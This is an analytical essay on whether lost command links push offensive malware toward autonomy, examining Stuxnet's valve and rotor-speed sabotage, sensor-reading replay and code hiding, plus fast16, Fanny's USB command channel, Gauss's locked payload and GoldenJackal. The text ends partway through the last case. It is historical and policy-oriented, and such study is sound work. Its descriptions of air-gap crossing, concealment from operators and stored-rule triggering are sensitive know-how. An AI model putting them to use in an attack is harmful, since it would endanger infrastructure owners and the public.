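# Loss of command links as a driver of autonomy in offensive cyber tools

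## How operators command malware, and what happens when they cannot reach it

Malware is software that someone puts on a computer to act against the owner's interests. In a serious intrusion, it usually has an operator, a person or team who reads the data it sends back, picks the next machine, sends new instructions and decides when to steal or break something. This requires two-way communication. Some targets, including certain power, military and nuclear installations, are on networks from which no message can return. An operator who gets a program into such a network may never learn whether it arrived, and cannot correct it if it lands on the wrong machine or tell it to wait another week. The program must therefore already contain instructions for any remaining decisions, unless the operator finds another way to deliver them.

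That practical problem may explain why offensive cyber tools act on their own. Operators hand decisions to a tool because they cannot reach it when it must act. This link-loss argument is plausible and may well be right for some tools. But tools also run unattended on networks that their operators can reach, so a tool can be autonomous and lack a command link without one explaining the other.

### What the link carries

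Security researchers call the channel between operator and malware command and control, or C2. It connects the operator to an implant, malware that stays on a target machine to act there or await orders. The payload is the part of a malicious program that produces the intended effect, such as copying files or wrecking a pump. Lin notes in *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons* that operators can update a payload remotely only if a communications channel is available, and that in some operations a person with remote access does the payload's work by hand. Without a link, operators can do neither, so the payload stays as it was when released.

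The computer scientists Baiardi and Sammartino argue that malware is fragile and that the infrastructure behind it partly compensates, because it lets the attacker coordinate and update a weapon's modules even after deployment. An operator who loses the link therefore loses the ability to stop, correct or withdraw a tool after release, as well as the ability to signal it to start.

The problem is most severe in industrial control systems, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as a power grid or a plant. Much of the machinery is directly controlled by small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes how a controller compares a sensor reading, such as a temperature, with a set point and sends a command to a valve, switch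 or motor. This cycle repeats at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. Engineers can change a PLC's instructions from a workstation on the plant's network.

An intruder who can do the same may damage equipment or endanger lives, so plant owners have a strong reason to keep these systems off the internet. Early systems were largely isolated because, as NIST recounts, they ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware and had little in common with office computers. Much of that isolation disappeared when owners wanted business data and remote access and adopted standard computers and operating systems, so an industrial system may now be reachable from outside. An intruder's options depend on which kind of link the plant leaves open.

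### Four conditions of the link

A protected network has a true air gap when it has no network connection to outside networks. People still carry files across the gap because plants need software and data. In guidance on isolating vital systems, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that isolated plants will rely on removable media such as USB drives, and that the machines staff use to check those drives for malicious code may miss updates. Malware can cross an air gap on removable media, but its operators cannot then send it live orders across the gap.

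Other plants divide their networks into layers and connect the layers through intermediate machines. NIST recommends a buffer zone with firewalls, so that no traffic passes directly between the corporate network and the industrial one. This slows an intruder down but doesn't necessarily cut the command link. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' techniques, describes internal proxies, which are compromised machines that relay orders to others deeper in the network. MITRE's *Command and Control* entry for industrial networks lists operator screens, engineering workstations, supervisory servers and the databases that store process readings among the devices that can carry such commands. An operator can keep making every important decision as long as the chain of relays holds. If a one-way gateway only lets readings out, however, an implant might be able to send reports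 to its operator but never receive an answer.

A third possibility is that the link works for months and then fails in a crisis. The Australian guidance describes a step-by-step isolation plan for a fictitious electricity company. Remote workers lose access to the industrial network first, then on-site staff lose their remote access to it. Next the company cuts all connections between industrial and other systems, then the less important links to the industrial networks of its peers, and finally everything. The company sets the trigger for each step in advance. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on isolating vital systems* lists New Zealand, British and US agencies among the partners, so several countries share this idea. TechInformed reported that the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, tells infrastructure companies to plan on the assumption that telecommunications and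 internet may be unreliable and that intruders may already have some access to the industrial network.

Engineers and soldiers would call this a contested network, meaning that the defender or the conflict may cut, filter or monitor its links at any time. It is probably the strongest support today for the argument that link loss drives autonomy. The Australian agency says that state-sponsored intruders position themselves in infrastructure to disrupt it in a crisis or conflict. If plants disconnect in the same crisis, the intruders lose contact just when they want to cause the disruption. But the intruders had a working link beforehand and could have used it to study the plant and leave detailed instructions. The guidance also acknowledges that complete physical isolation may not be feasible for companies with dispersed sites or services that must be connected to the internet.

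In the remaining condition, the link works but the operator avoids using it. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that attacks usually take place inside the defender's network, so too much communication with an implant could alert the defender. The traffic may also have to run through obfuscation networks that hide the attacker's identity and location. Operators can lower the risk of detection by making C2 traffic look ordinary, and much of MITRE's catalogue consists of methods for doing this. Because the operator still has the link and chooses not to use it, a tool built for this situation is better evidence for stealth as a motive than for link loss.

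### Five decisions

The term "autonomous" does not specify which decisions a tool makes without its operator. Lin treats four of them separately: which machine to target, where to spread, how long to wait before running the payload, and what effect to produce. A fifth is when to stop. "Decision" here means a point that either a person or the program's code has to settle, and does not imply that the program has a mind.

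In a hypothetical example, someone writes a program to switch off the refrigeration in a fish warehouse. The warehouse is online at first, so the operator can send commands to the program. A second version enters after the owner has taken the warehouse offline.

| Decision | Settled how, with a link | Settled how, without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Where to spread | By code: copy to every reachable machine | By code: the same rule |
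| Which machine is the target | By the operator, after reading reports | By code: the controller that matches a stored model number |
| When to act | By the operator | By code: a stored date |
| What effect to produce | By code: compressor off | By code: the same effect |
| When to stop | By the operator | By nobody, unless the author wrote an expiry rule |

The online version already spreads autonomously because its author wanted it on many machines, not because it lacked a command link. Its timing is still entirely up to the operator. Disconnecting the warehouse shifts both the choice of target and the timing from the operator to the code, and only these two changes support the argument that losing command links drives autonomy.

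The offline version has only preprogrammed autonomy, meaning that it acts without an operator by following rules and conditions fixed before release. If the owner has replaced the refrigeration controller with a different model, the stored model number matches nothing and the program does nothing. A program with adaptive autonomy would choose steps that nobody fixed before release, such as examining the unfamiliar controller and working out how to switch it off. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, Vignard (2017) asks when an "automated" response to a cyber threat becomes autonomous. She does not set a threshold, but she expects machine learning to separate merely automated weapons from those with significant autonomy in decision-making.

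Good intelligence about a target can make up for a tool's inability to adapt. Lin stresses that a cyber weapon generally depends on accurate, detailed and timely information about its target, and may have no effect without it. An operator who knows the target's systems down to the model number can rely on fixed rules, but an operator without that knowledge needs either a command link or a more capable tool. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that reliable AI agents could reduce the need for remote command by making tactical decisions themselves, and possibly operational or strategic ones. It also cautions that an agent running on the target's own machines may have too little memory and computing power to perform well.

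The decision to stop gets less attention than the others, and it may be the one where a missing operator matters most. Lin's example is the Morris worm of 1988, a self-spreading program whose author meant it to install itself only once on each machine. An error in the code that limited copying made the worm copy itself repeatedly, and machines crashed. It reached around 6,000 systems, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time.

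### The argument and its weak points

Set out in steps, the link-loss argument runs as follows.

1. When the tool must act, the operator cannot exchange messages with it.
2. At least one of the five decisions falls due while the operator is out of contact.
3. The operator still wants the target and has no acceptable substitute for the link.
4. With a working link, the operator would have kept that decision for a person.
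5. So the operator builds the decision into the tool, and does so because the link is missing.

The conclusion is modest, since malware that acts on a stored date satisfies it. Anyone who expects lost links to push operators towards AI agents must also assume that fixed rules will fail against the targets operators care about, so only adaptive autonomy will work.

Premise 3 fails if the operator had another way to get a decision into the network. An insider (an employee, contractor or agent on site) can start the program by hand and perhaps report what happened. Operators can also send orders on removable media. MITRE describes this form of command and control (C2), in which people carry drives between an internet-connected machine and a disconnected one, and malware on the two machines uses the drives to exchange commands and files. Orders sent by this store-and-forward method arrive late,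 but a person still gives them after seeing some results.

A hidden radio or relay can restore something close to a live link. The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA can spy on computers via radio, Snowden leaks show* (2014), which relayed a New York Times report, described radio transceivers that the US National Security Agency hid in ordinary-looking USB plugs and that could send stolen data to relay stations up to eight miles away. Related devices were tiny circuit boards installed in computers at the factory or secretly on site, so an operator may need an accomplice to put the hardware in place. The operator can also abandon the target or attack an easier one nearby. Outsiders will seldom hear of operations abandoned for lack of a link, so the known cases are mostly those in which the operator went ahead.

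Premise 4 is harder to check because it concerns what the operator would have done in different circumstances. It is false if the operator had another sufficient reason to automate, and there are several possible reasons.

- Speed. Vignard puts speed of response first among the attractions of autonomy in cyber operations, and broken links do not appear in her short list at all. Her main example is a 2016 contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which machines had to find and patch software flaws within seconds instead of the usual months. Inside a plant, some control loops run too fast for anyone at a remote keyboard.
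- Scale. A program that copies itself can reach more machines than a team could visit.
- Synchronised timing. Lin notes that a large effect may require simultaneous attacks on many different targets. Stored times can be easier to coordinate than a roomful of people typing.
- Stealth. Fewer messages give the defender fewer chances to notice, as with the link that works and stays silent.
- Few staff. A small team may automate routine steps simply because it has nobody to do them.

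These motives can lead attackers to delegate command even when doing so makes the operation worse. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* warns that attackers may delegate command to AI systems for speed or scale and end up with less reliable decisions and more mistakes.

Malware analysts can often tell from code which decisions a tool made without its operator, but they usually have to infer why its developers designed it that way. Good evidence for premise 4 would be a tool that takes orders while a channel is open and falls back on stored rules when it closes, or a team that works by hand on connected targets and automates only for isolated ones. A timer used on a network that the operator could reach at any hour would be evidence against it. Every case that follows, from Stuxnet, the worm that reached an isolated Iranian enrichment plant, to drones cut off from their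 pilots by jamming, has to be checked against both lists: the other ways operators could have delivered the decision, and the reasons they might have automated it anyway.

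## 2005–2012: Stuxnet and the isolated enrichment plant at Natanz

Stuxnet is a worm written to damage uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. It is probably the best single case for the argument that loss of command links drives autonomy. The plant's control systems probably had no connection to the internet, and the damage had to build up over months without anyone suspecting software. Press reports attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, but neither government has confirmed it.

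The Belarusian antivirus company VirusBlokAda reported the worm in June 2010. The US security company Symantec then analysed the 2009 and 2010 versions, known as 1.x, and published the fullest edition of its *Stuxnet Dossier* in February 2011. Two years later, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues revealed an older version in *Stuxnet 0.5*, which analysed a sample submitted to a public malware scanner in November 2007. The control-system specialist Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, combined analysis of the code with photographs and other evidence about the plant.

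### The plant and the two attacks

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a fast rotor to separate the lighter uranium from the heavier. Natanz ran its centrifuges in groups of 164 called cascades, each with 15 stages. Gas entered at stage ten, and enriched product left at one end and depleted gas (the tails) at the other. Iran's model, the IR-1, was an old design that broke often. According to Langner, Iran tolerated this because it could build centrifuges faster than they broke. A protection system closed three valves around any centrifuge that began to vibrate, so the rest of the cascade kept running. Exhaust valves released excess pressure.

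Version 0.5 attacked this protection system. It closed valves so that gas kept flowing into a cascade but could not get out, which raised the pressure on the rotors. The 1.x versions changed the speed of the rotors instead.

### Why the authors put the sabotage in the program

Engineers program a plant's controllers (PLCs) from ordinary Windows computers, many of which are not connected to any network. Symantec argued that the attackers could control Stuxnet through a command server, but put everything the sabotage needed into the program itself because the computer used to program the PLCs was "unlikely to have outbound Internet access". Symantec labels this attack scenario as speculation based on the worm's technical features.

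In the later analysis, McDonald and colleagues wrote more directly that Stuxnet had to end up on networks without internet access and "therefore it has been designed to be autonomous", which reduced the need for detailed remote control. This is very nearly the argument that loss of command links drives autonomy, but they inferred the motive from the code. They also inferred the plant's isolation, calling the final target network "likely isolated".

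### Getting in and finding the controllers

Version 0.5 spread only through project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the company's controllers. When someone plugged a removable drive into an infected computer, the worm infected the project archives on the drive. Opening one of those archives in Step 7 on another computer infected that computer too. This method was slow, but it tended to reach control engineers' computers, since few other people open such files.

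The 1.x versions spread far more widely. They could infect Windows computers that had no Siemens software, using USB drives, shared folders and flaws in Windows. They could also infect servers running WinCC, the Siemens program for monitoring a plant. Symantec thought the worm probably spread through an organisation over local networks, then reached programming laptops that were never connected to an untrusted network by USB drive.

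Langner offers two explanations for the change. The attackers may have lost the ability to infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or outside parties they could not reach may have installed the drive system. If either is right, the attackers, who had never had a network link to the plant, gave the worm more freedom to spread because they lost access to people.

Version 0.5 recognised its target by reading the labels that the plant's engineers had given to valves and sensors. A label had to name one of 18 cascades and a module between A21 and A28, which matches the naming of modules at Natanz. Stage and centrifuge numbers had to fit the plant's layout. The program then scored the cascades and picked the top six. It repeated the check when engineers loaded a new configuration.

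The 1.x versions looked for a smaller type of Siemens controller with a particular communications module. The controller had to be connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, made by Fararo Paya in Tehran, Vacon in Finland, or both. The motors also had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz.

All of this autonomy was preprogrammed, and it was brittle. Langner points out that any change of configuration could have made the valve attack ineffective, or caused it to crash the controller's program and so exposed it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages per cascade, and version 0.5 could not work out a new attack for the new layout.

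### Waiting, striking and hiding

Before attacking, version 0.5 waited for the plant to settle, which could take about 30 days. It checked that at least one cascade had run for more than 35 days, or that all of them together had run for more than 297. Most pressures also had to be within the expected range, and the valves had to have stopped changing state. Once all these conditions were met, the program recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings.

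The program then played the recording back in a loop while it closed the valves. It shut off 110 of a cascade's 164 centrifuges from the piping. These were all the centrifuges at the two ends and half or more in the stages between, except the feed stage, where it shut off none. The program moved to its final steps when pressure near the feed passed five times the expected value, or when one of several timers ran out, the longest after two hours and three minutes. About ten minutes later, it reset itself and began waiting again.

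The speed attack of the 1.x versions had a simpler trigger. The program counted readings from the motors until it had about 13 days' worth, waited two more hours, and raised the speed to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. Langner converts this to 84,600 revolutions per minute, compared with the normal 63,000. About 27 days later, the program slowed the rotors almost to a standstill, at 2 hertz, then brought them back up to 1,064 hertz, which took about 50 minutes in all. The two routines then alternated, roughly a month apart. An IR-1 rotor vibrates as it speeds up or slows down through certain critical speeds, and it can break each time.

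When one controller finished its wait, code on the Windows computer started the others under its control at almost the same time. This synchronised the attack across cascades without anyone giving a signal.

Langner and Symantec both give accounts in which staff would have seen normal values during the speed attack, but they disagree about why. Symantec says the program recorded normal frequencies and fed them to the WinCC screens. Langner says only the valve attack used recorded values, and calls the opposite view the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. On his account, the speed attack suspended the legitimate control code, so the controller's memory stopped updating and any screen that read from it would have kept showing the last normal speed.

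The worm also hid its code from the engineers. If someone used an infected computer to read a program back from the controller, the worm supplied a clean copy. Symantec says the suspended code may have included the routine for a safe shutdown, so staff who noticed trouble might not have been able to stop the machines properly. Langner thinks experienced staff would still have heard 164 rotors slowing down and speeding up again if they had taken off their ear protection in the cascade hall.

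### Limits and end dates

Version 0.5 stopped contacting its command servers after 11 January 2009 and stopped spreading after 4 July 2009. The 1.x versions stopped infecting new machines after 24 June 2012. The worm did not install itself on computers that had a certain marker, and it deleted itself from a USB drive once the drive had infected three machines. Both generations included a routine to uninstall the worm.

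The dates apply to infection and communication. According to Symantec, the sabotage code in an infected controller waits after each attack and then begins another. To end the campaign early, an operator would have needed a way to reach the controller or would have had to rely on Iranian engineers to find and remove the code.

The first known 1.x version dates from 22 June 2009, twelve days before its predecessor was due to stop spreading. That looks like a planned replacement. If so, the end date partly substituted for a recall, because the old version would stop spreading without a command on machines that nobody could reach, and the operators could send in a new one.

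### What people still decided

Stuxnet 0.5 used four command servers. Its operators could make it download new code and update itself, but could not give it detailed orders. The 1.x versions reported to two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, sending the infected computer's name, its version of Windows and whether it ran the Siemens software. The server could reply with any program for the computer to run, but Symantec had not seen the attackers send one by the time it published its dossier.

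Updates could also reach machines with no internet connection. When two infected computers on a local network connected, they compared versions, and the one with the newer copy sent it to the other. One updated copy on a USB stick could start this process inside an isolated plant. The operators therefore had a slow way to send in new instructions, similar to the USB command channels in espionage tools but cruder.

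They made use of new versions, if not necessarily of this route. The releases that Symantec recovered differ in method and in target.

| Version | Date | How it spread | What it attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | In circulation by November 2007 | Siemens project files | Valves |
| 1.001 | 22 June 2009 | Also USB drives and local networks | Rotor speeds |
| 1.100 | 1 March 2010 | Also a Windows flaw that ran code when someone viewed a USB drive | Rotor speeds |
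| 1.101 | 14 April 2010 | As in 1.100 | Rotor speeds |

Each copy of the worm logs the computers it has passed through, so Symantec could trace about 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The attackers hit one of the organisations three times, in June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010. The time between finishing a version and infecting a first machine with it averaged 19 days, and the shortest was 12 hours. The Langner Group's *Matching Langner's Stuxnet Analysis and Symantec's Dossier Update* (2011) called this reconstruction plausible, but the firm could not verify it because it had no access to the data.

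People chose the organisations, the release dates and the type of attack, and they revised those choices over at least two and a half years. The program operated on its own during the weeks between these decisions.

Stuxnet's developers needed to know the plant in detail beforehand, including its labels, the size of each stage, the makes of the drives and the normal speed of the rotors. Symantec suggested that an insider had stolen the design documents, or that an early version of the worm had fetched them. It estimated that five to ten core developers may have needed six months, with a copy of the control equipment to test on. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier on Security, 2013) reproduced an estimate, apparently from Langner, that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack, including the cost of a working mock-up of an IR-1 cascade with real uranium hexafluoride.

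An insider may also have carried the worm in. Symantec raised this only as a possibility, and added that a contractor could have done it unknowingly. Yahoo News in 2019 and the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant in 2024 reported that the operation did have an insider. An insider is a substitute for the command link, which bears on the third premise of the link-loss argument, that the operator has no acceptable substitute. But even with an insider, the attackers had reason to leave the timing to code, because few people could stand in a cascade hall for a month watching pressures until the right moment, or close 110 sets of valves unnoticed.

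### The spread beyond Natanz

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. They connected from more than 40,000 internet addresses in over 155 countries. The count covers only machines that could contact the command servers, so it leaves out the isolated computers that the worm targeted.

The worm could spread itself over local networks and removable media, but not across the open internet. Symantec concluded that it had spread beyond its original targets through organisations that worked with them. The March 2010 version accounted for 69 percent of the 12,000 traced infections, which covered some 1,800 computer domains.

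Stuxnet's built-in limits did little to contain the infection. Each USB drive could infect only three computers, but each of those computers could infect more drives and spread the worm through its own network. The 2012 end date came two years after the worm's discovery. The target checks did limit the sabotage. A factory without the right controller and at least 33 of the right frequency converters would have had infected computers but no change in the speed of its motors.

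Those checks had at least one gap. The 1.x versions still contained parts of the old valve attack, unfinished and switched off. According to Symantec, if a controller of the larger type held a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, the leftover code could overwrite three values in that block and perhaps disrupt the controller. Stuxnet's developers do not appear to have intended either this flaw or the wider spread.

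The infections abroad don't fit the link-loss argument very well. A missing link can explain why nobody could recall the copies inside Natanz, but Symantec's count of a hundred thousand infected machines included only those that could reach a command server. Until the worm was exposed, the operators could have sent these machines a program that removed it. Perhaps they did not know how far the worm had spread, or they accepted the spread in order to reach the plant. Symantec leaned toward the second explanation.

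On 22 August 2010 Symantec noticed that reports of new infections from Iran had stopped, most likely because somebody there had blocked connections to the command servers. Without those connections, the worm could still spread, and it could still run its attack cycle in any controller it had already infected.

### How much damage it did

The number of centrifuges Stuxnet destroyed is not publicly known. Langner calls the outcome unclear because there is no public information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected. International inspectors' reports from 2009 show problems at Natanz, but these could have had another cause, because the IR-1 centrifuge often broke down on its own.

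The evidence for the valve attack is even thinner. McDonald and colleagues compared the plant's production figures with the dates of the worm's development and found dips in the amounts of gas fed in and uranium produced, as well as periods when the same amount of gas yielded less uranium. They did not claim that Stuxnet caused these changes. They thought the switch from valves to rotor speeds suggested that version 0.5 had not fully achieved its developers' goals.

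Analysts also disagree about how much damage the attackers intended. McDonald and colleagues note that the code expected pressure to reach five times its normal level, at which the equipment could suffer significant damage and the gas could even turn solid. Langner argues that solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges per controller and exposed the operation. In his view, pressure and the state of the centrifuges were closely monitored to avoid a catastrophe, and the aim was to wear out the rotors so that they would break early. He adds that the speed attack left the protection system running, although the code to disable it already existed. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) is closer to Langner's view, observing that an attack on six of 18 cascades could have damaged many centrifuges without making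 the plant's operator suspicious.

Langner's reading seems the more convincing of the two, mainly because the attackers put so much effort into disguise. If it is right, they may have had nearly as much trouble as later analysts in telling whether the attack worked, because they had designed the damage to look like ordinary breakdowns in a plant that probably could not send them reports. Langner does not know why the attackers changed tactics in 2009. He suggests that the valve attack may have achieved nothing or destroyed centrifuges only by accident, or that somebody wanted to try something new.

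### What a working link would have changed

Even with a reliable connection to the engineering computers at Natanz, the operators would have needed code to replay false readings inside a controller, because no person could feed in signals fast enough. They would probably also have automated the changes to valve and rotor settings, both for speed and to keep the cascades synchronized.

With a live link, the operators could have checked for themselves that they had found the right cascades, chosen the day of each attack, looked at the result, and called off the operation. The missing link most likely made a difference to these decisions about target, timing and stopping. But the month of waiting also had a second purpose, because breakdowns spread over a year look more like bad engineering than a cluster in one week does.

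Wettstein's *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2025) uses two worms, Stuxnet and Conficker, as its cases and finds low to medium levels of autonomy in current cyber operations. That seems about right for Stuxnet, which ran unattended for weeks at a time but followed a fixed plan. Some other writers have gone further and called it the first autonomous weapon.

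### An older tool, fast16

Stuxnet was not the first sabotage program to decide for itself when to act. *fast16* (2026), by the security company SentinelOne, describes a tool whose main components carry build dates from summer 2005. The company places it at least five years before Stuxnet, but that is true only when counting from Stuxnet's discovery. Stuxnet's earliest command servers date from November 2005, so the two projects may have been under way at almost the same time. fast16's developers are unknown, but its name appears in a leaked list that operators of the US National Security Agency used to recognise other programs on a target machine. The instruction beside the name was that there was nothing to see and they should carry on.

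The program tampers with calculations. Symantec's *Fast16* confirms two of the program's targets, LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. The program's main routines act only when a simulation involves high explosives and the density of the simulated material passes 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only under the shock compression of an implosion bomb. From that point the program reports a shrinking fraction of the true pressure, so the design would have seemed to engineers to fall short. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* names Iran as the likely target, but this is not proven.

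fast16 was about as autonomous as Stuxnet on the five decisions. It spread by itself, but only to machines on the local network, and did not install on computers with any of 18 security products. It identified the right software and kind of simulation, then changed the results without orders.

Neither company attributes this to a missing command link. SentinelOne found a small reporting component, which passed the names of new network connections to another program on the same computer, but neither analysis describes a server through which operators steered the tool. A weapons laboratory may well have been offline, so link loss remains a possible motive. But the task is enough to explain the design, because the program had to alter numbers in the middle of a calculation, and an operator would have left that to code even with a perfect connection. SentinelOne's explanation for the automatic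 spread doesn't involve command links either. If every computer in the building produced the same wrong answer, engineers could not expose the error by repeating the calculation on another one.

People were still adjusting fast16 from outside. Its rules fall into nine or ten groups, each for a different build of the simulation software. One group for an older build seems to have been added after the group for a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers noticed something odd and returned to the older build, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, the attackers had some way of learning which version the engineers were using, though perhaps not through fast16 itself.

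## 2006–2024: espionage tools that carry commands across air gaps on USB drives

Most of the known malware for air-gapped networks steals documents, and about half of it can receive commands while doing so. The commands travel on USB drives, as Stuxnet's updates could, and may arrive days after the operator wrote them. For an operator who can accept that delay, USB drives are an adequate substitute for a live link, so the third premise of the link-loss argument fails.

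"Jumping the air gap: 15 years of nation-state effort" (2021), a survey by the Slovak security company ESET, compares all the tools of this kind that the company knew of.

### Seventeen frameworks

ESET's researchers found no precise technical definition of malware for air-gapped networks, so they agreed on one after some debate. It required a hidden offline channel between the isolated system and the attacker, running either in both directions or only outwards. Seventeen "frameworks", ESET's word for sets of malicious programs that work together, met this definition. Four of them came to light in the first half of 2020. ESET worked mainly from the published findings of more than ten organisations. It had no samples of three frameworks, which it knew only from Vault 7, a leak of CIA documents.

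All 17 frameworks ran on Windows and used USB drives to move data across the air gap. All of them, even Stuxnet, also did some spying. SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage* quotes ESET's explanation that Stuxnet collected information about Siemens engineering projects on the computers it infected.

ESET calls most of the frameworks "connected". The attackers first infect an internet-connected computer, and the malware then infects any USB drive plugged into it. An employee unknowingly carries the infected drive to the isolated network. When the drive returns to the connected computer, that computer sends the stolen data to the attackers. The rarer "offline" frameworks involve no internet-connected computer. Everything about them suggests that an operator or collaborator on site prepares the drive, runs the malware, takes the data away and may also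 bring new commands.

About half of the 17 frameworks only carry data out. The program on the isolated side has a fixed list of tasks, usually surveying the system and stealing files, which the attackers cannot change. These tools act without an operator on networks that no operator can reach, but link loss alone doesn't explain why they take no new orders. A drive that carries stolen files out can often carry commands back in, as the other half of the frameworks show. ESET gives no general reason why the developers of the one-way tools left this out. The most likely reason may be that a program written to copy every Word document it finds has little need for further orders.

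Most of the two-way frameworks accept only a few commands, such as stealing files that match a pattern or running a program stored on the drive. The second command lets an operator change almost anything about the operation, though slowly, by sending in a new program.

### How long an order takes

Suppose a clerk in a ministry carries a USB drive from an office computer, which is online, to a records computer, which isn't. She makes the trip every Tuesday and Friday morning and is back at the office computer by noon. Both computers are infected.

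On Tuesday the implant on the records computer writes a list of file names to the drive. The office computer sends the list to the operator at noon, and on Wednesday the operator picks out 30 documents. The order stays on the office computer until Friday morning, when the clerk plugs in the drive to load some files. The drive then carries the order to the records computer and brings the documents back on the same trip. The operator gets them three days after seeing the list.

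The exchange takes longer if something happens on the records computer just after one of the clerk's visits, because the report has to wait for the next visit and the operator's answer for the one after that. An answer therefore arrives three to seven days after the event that prompted it, provided that the clerk doesn't miss a visit or lose the drive.

| Task | How long the opportunity lasts | Can the operator decide? |
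|---|---|---|
| Copy a signed contract from the archive | Months | Yes |
| Copy a draft that staff delete after two days | Two days | No, but a stored rule to copy all new files would catch it |
| Begin an action on a date three weeks away | Known in advance | Yes, because the order can contain the date |
| React when an alarm sends a technician to search the computer | Minutes or hours | No |

In the last case, suppose the technician starts searching on a Saturday. A note about the search leaves on Tuesday, and the operator's order to delete the implant arrives that Friday, six days after the search began. The implant can delete itself in time only if its author gave it a rule for doing so.

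The code therefore needs to make only the decisions that can't wait for the drive to arrive. In a power plant, the same clerk could carry in an order setting the date of an attack, but the tool's operator could not respond to a pressure reading in time by relying on her.

### Fanny and the slow channel

*Equation Group* (2015), a report by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes one of the clearest examples of delayed command, a worm called Fanny. A group of intruders that Kaspersky calls the Equation group created Fanny in 2008, apparently to map air-gapped networks. Fanny exploited two software flaws that Stuxnet later used, and Kaspersky concluded that the Equation group and Stuxnet's developers were either the same people or worked closely together.

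Kaspersky's *A Fanny Equation* explains that Fanny first tries to reach a command server over the internet and can download further programs if it succeeds. Without a connection, it uses the USB drive. It reserves about one megabyte on any new drive, in a form Windows does not display, and fills it with basic information about the computer, including the user's name, the company's name and a list of running programs. When the drive reaches an infected computer with internet access, Fanny sends this information to the server. The operators can put commands in the same hidden space, for example to copy a particular file onto the drive or to change the worm's settings. Fanny carries them out when someone next plugs the drive into the isolated computer.

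Kaspersky calls this method "extremely slow". Commands move only when someone carries the drive between computers, and the developers had to write their own software to handle the drive's file system. They evidently made this effort because they wanted to keep choosing files and commands themselves. When Fanny loses contact, it falls back on a slower way of receiving commands, not on stored rules. This is evidence against the argument that losing command links drives autonomy, at least for espionage tools.

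The worm's code controlled its spread through a counter in each copy, which went down with every successful infection. When the counter reached one, the worm cleaned the drive and stopped spreading. This limited the length of each chain of infections but not the number of chains. Kaspersky later took over the address of Fanny's command server and, over five months in 2014 and 2015, saw more than 11,200 internet addresses contact it. Nearly 60 percent were in Pakistan. These copies could still reach a server more than six years after the worm was created, so the lack of a command link does not explain why they were still running. The operators had presumably lost interest in them.

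Another of the group's tools, EquationDrug, does appear to switch from operators' commands to a stored rule when the link fails. It contains a countdown timer, and Kaspersky presumes that the tool deletes itself if no commands arrive for several months. This fits the link-loss argument, although the rule only ends the operation.

Where the group had a connection, it also left the choice of target to people. It first installed a small program called DoubleFantasy to confirm that a victim was the intended one. It sent EquationDrug or a more advanced successor only after that confirmation.

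### Gauss and the locked payload

The developers of Gauss, another espionage tool, programmed it to select targets automatically. Kaspersky (2012) recorded more than 2,500 infections between late May and mid-August 2012, most of them in the Middle East. Gauss stole browser passwords and online bank account details. The USB sticks it infected also carried an encrypted payload that can run only on a computer with specific software installed.

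Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains how Gauss decrypts its payload only on its intended target. The malware lists the folders in which Windows looks for software and adds any installed program whose folder name starts with a special symbol or a letter from a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. It then combines the names in pairs and runs each pair 10,000 times through a calculation that turns text into a number and can't be reversed. If the result matches a number stored in the malware, Gauss derives the decryption key from the same pair of names; if no pair matches, the payload stays unreadable.

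An analyst who has the malware but not the target computer therefore has to guess the names. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked cryptographers for help. It noted that the encrypted section was large enough to hold code like Stuxnet's for attacking industrial control systems, but it could not tell what the payload did or whom it targeted.

The blog post *On Gauss* (2012) treats the use of USB sticks as a good sign that the target was air-gapped. It says the designers of Gauss used encryption for a different reason, presumably to keep researchers from taking it apart as quickly as they had Stuxnet, whose target equipment they had identified.

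Both explanations may be right, for different parts of the design. With a live link, the operators could have checked each victim and sent the payload only to the right one, as the Equation group did with DoubleFantasy. Without a link, the payload had to travel on every stick, where anybody might find it, so it was worth locking. This is an inference from how the tool works. But the malware on the sticks also collected a good deal of information about each computer and wrote it back to the drive, so the operators may have had a slow way of receiving reports from their target. They must in any case have learned the two folder names somehow.

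Such a lock also doesn't prove that the attackers lacked a link. GrayFish, the Equation group's successor to EquationDrug, is tied to a single machine because it decrypts itself with a key derived from the identity of the victim's Windows folder. Yet the group could install it through attacks on web browsers, which gave them a connection to the machine.

### GoldenJackal, 2019 to 2024

The group GoldenJackal has spied on governments and diplomats since at least 2019. In 2024 ESET described two toolsets that the group had built for air-gapped systems. The group used the earlier one in August 2019 at a South Asian embassy in Belarus. ESET reconstructs the exchange roughly as follows.

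1. Malware on an embassy computer with internet access copies itself to a USB drive.
2. Someone plugs the drive into an isolated computer and opens what looks like a folder. The malware installs itself and writes information about the computer to the drive.
3. The drive returns to the connected computer. A program that ESET named GoldenDealer sends the information to a server, which replies with one or more programs to run.
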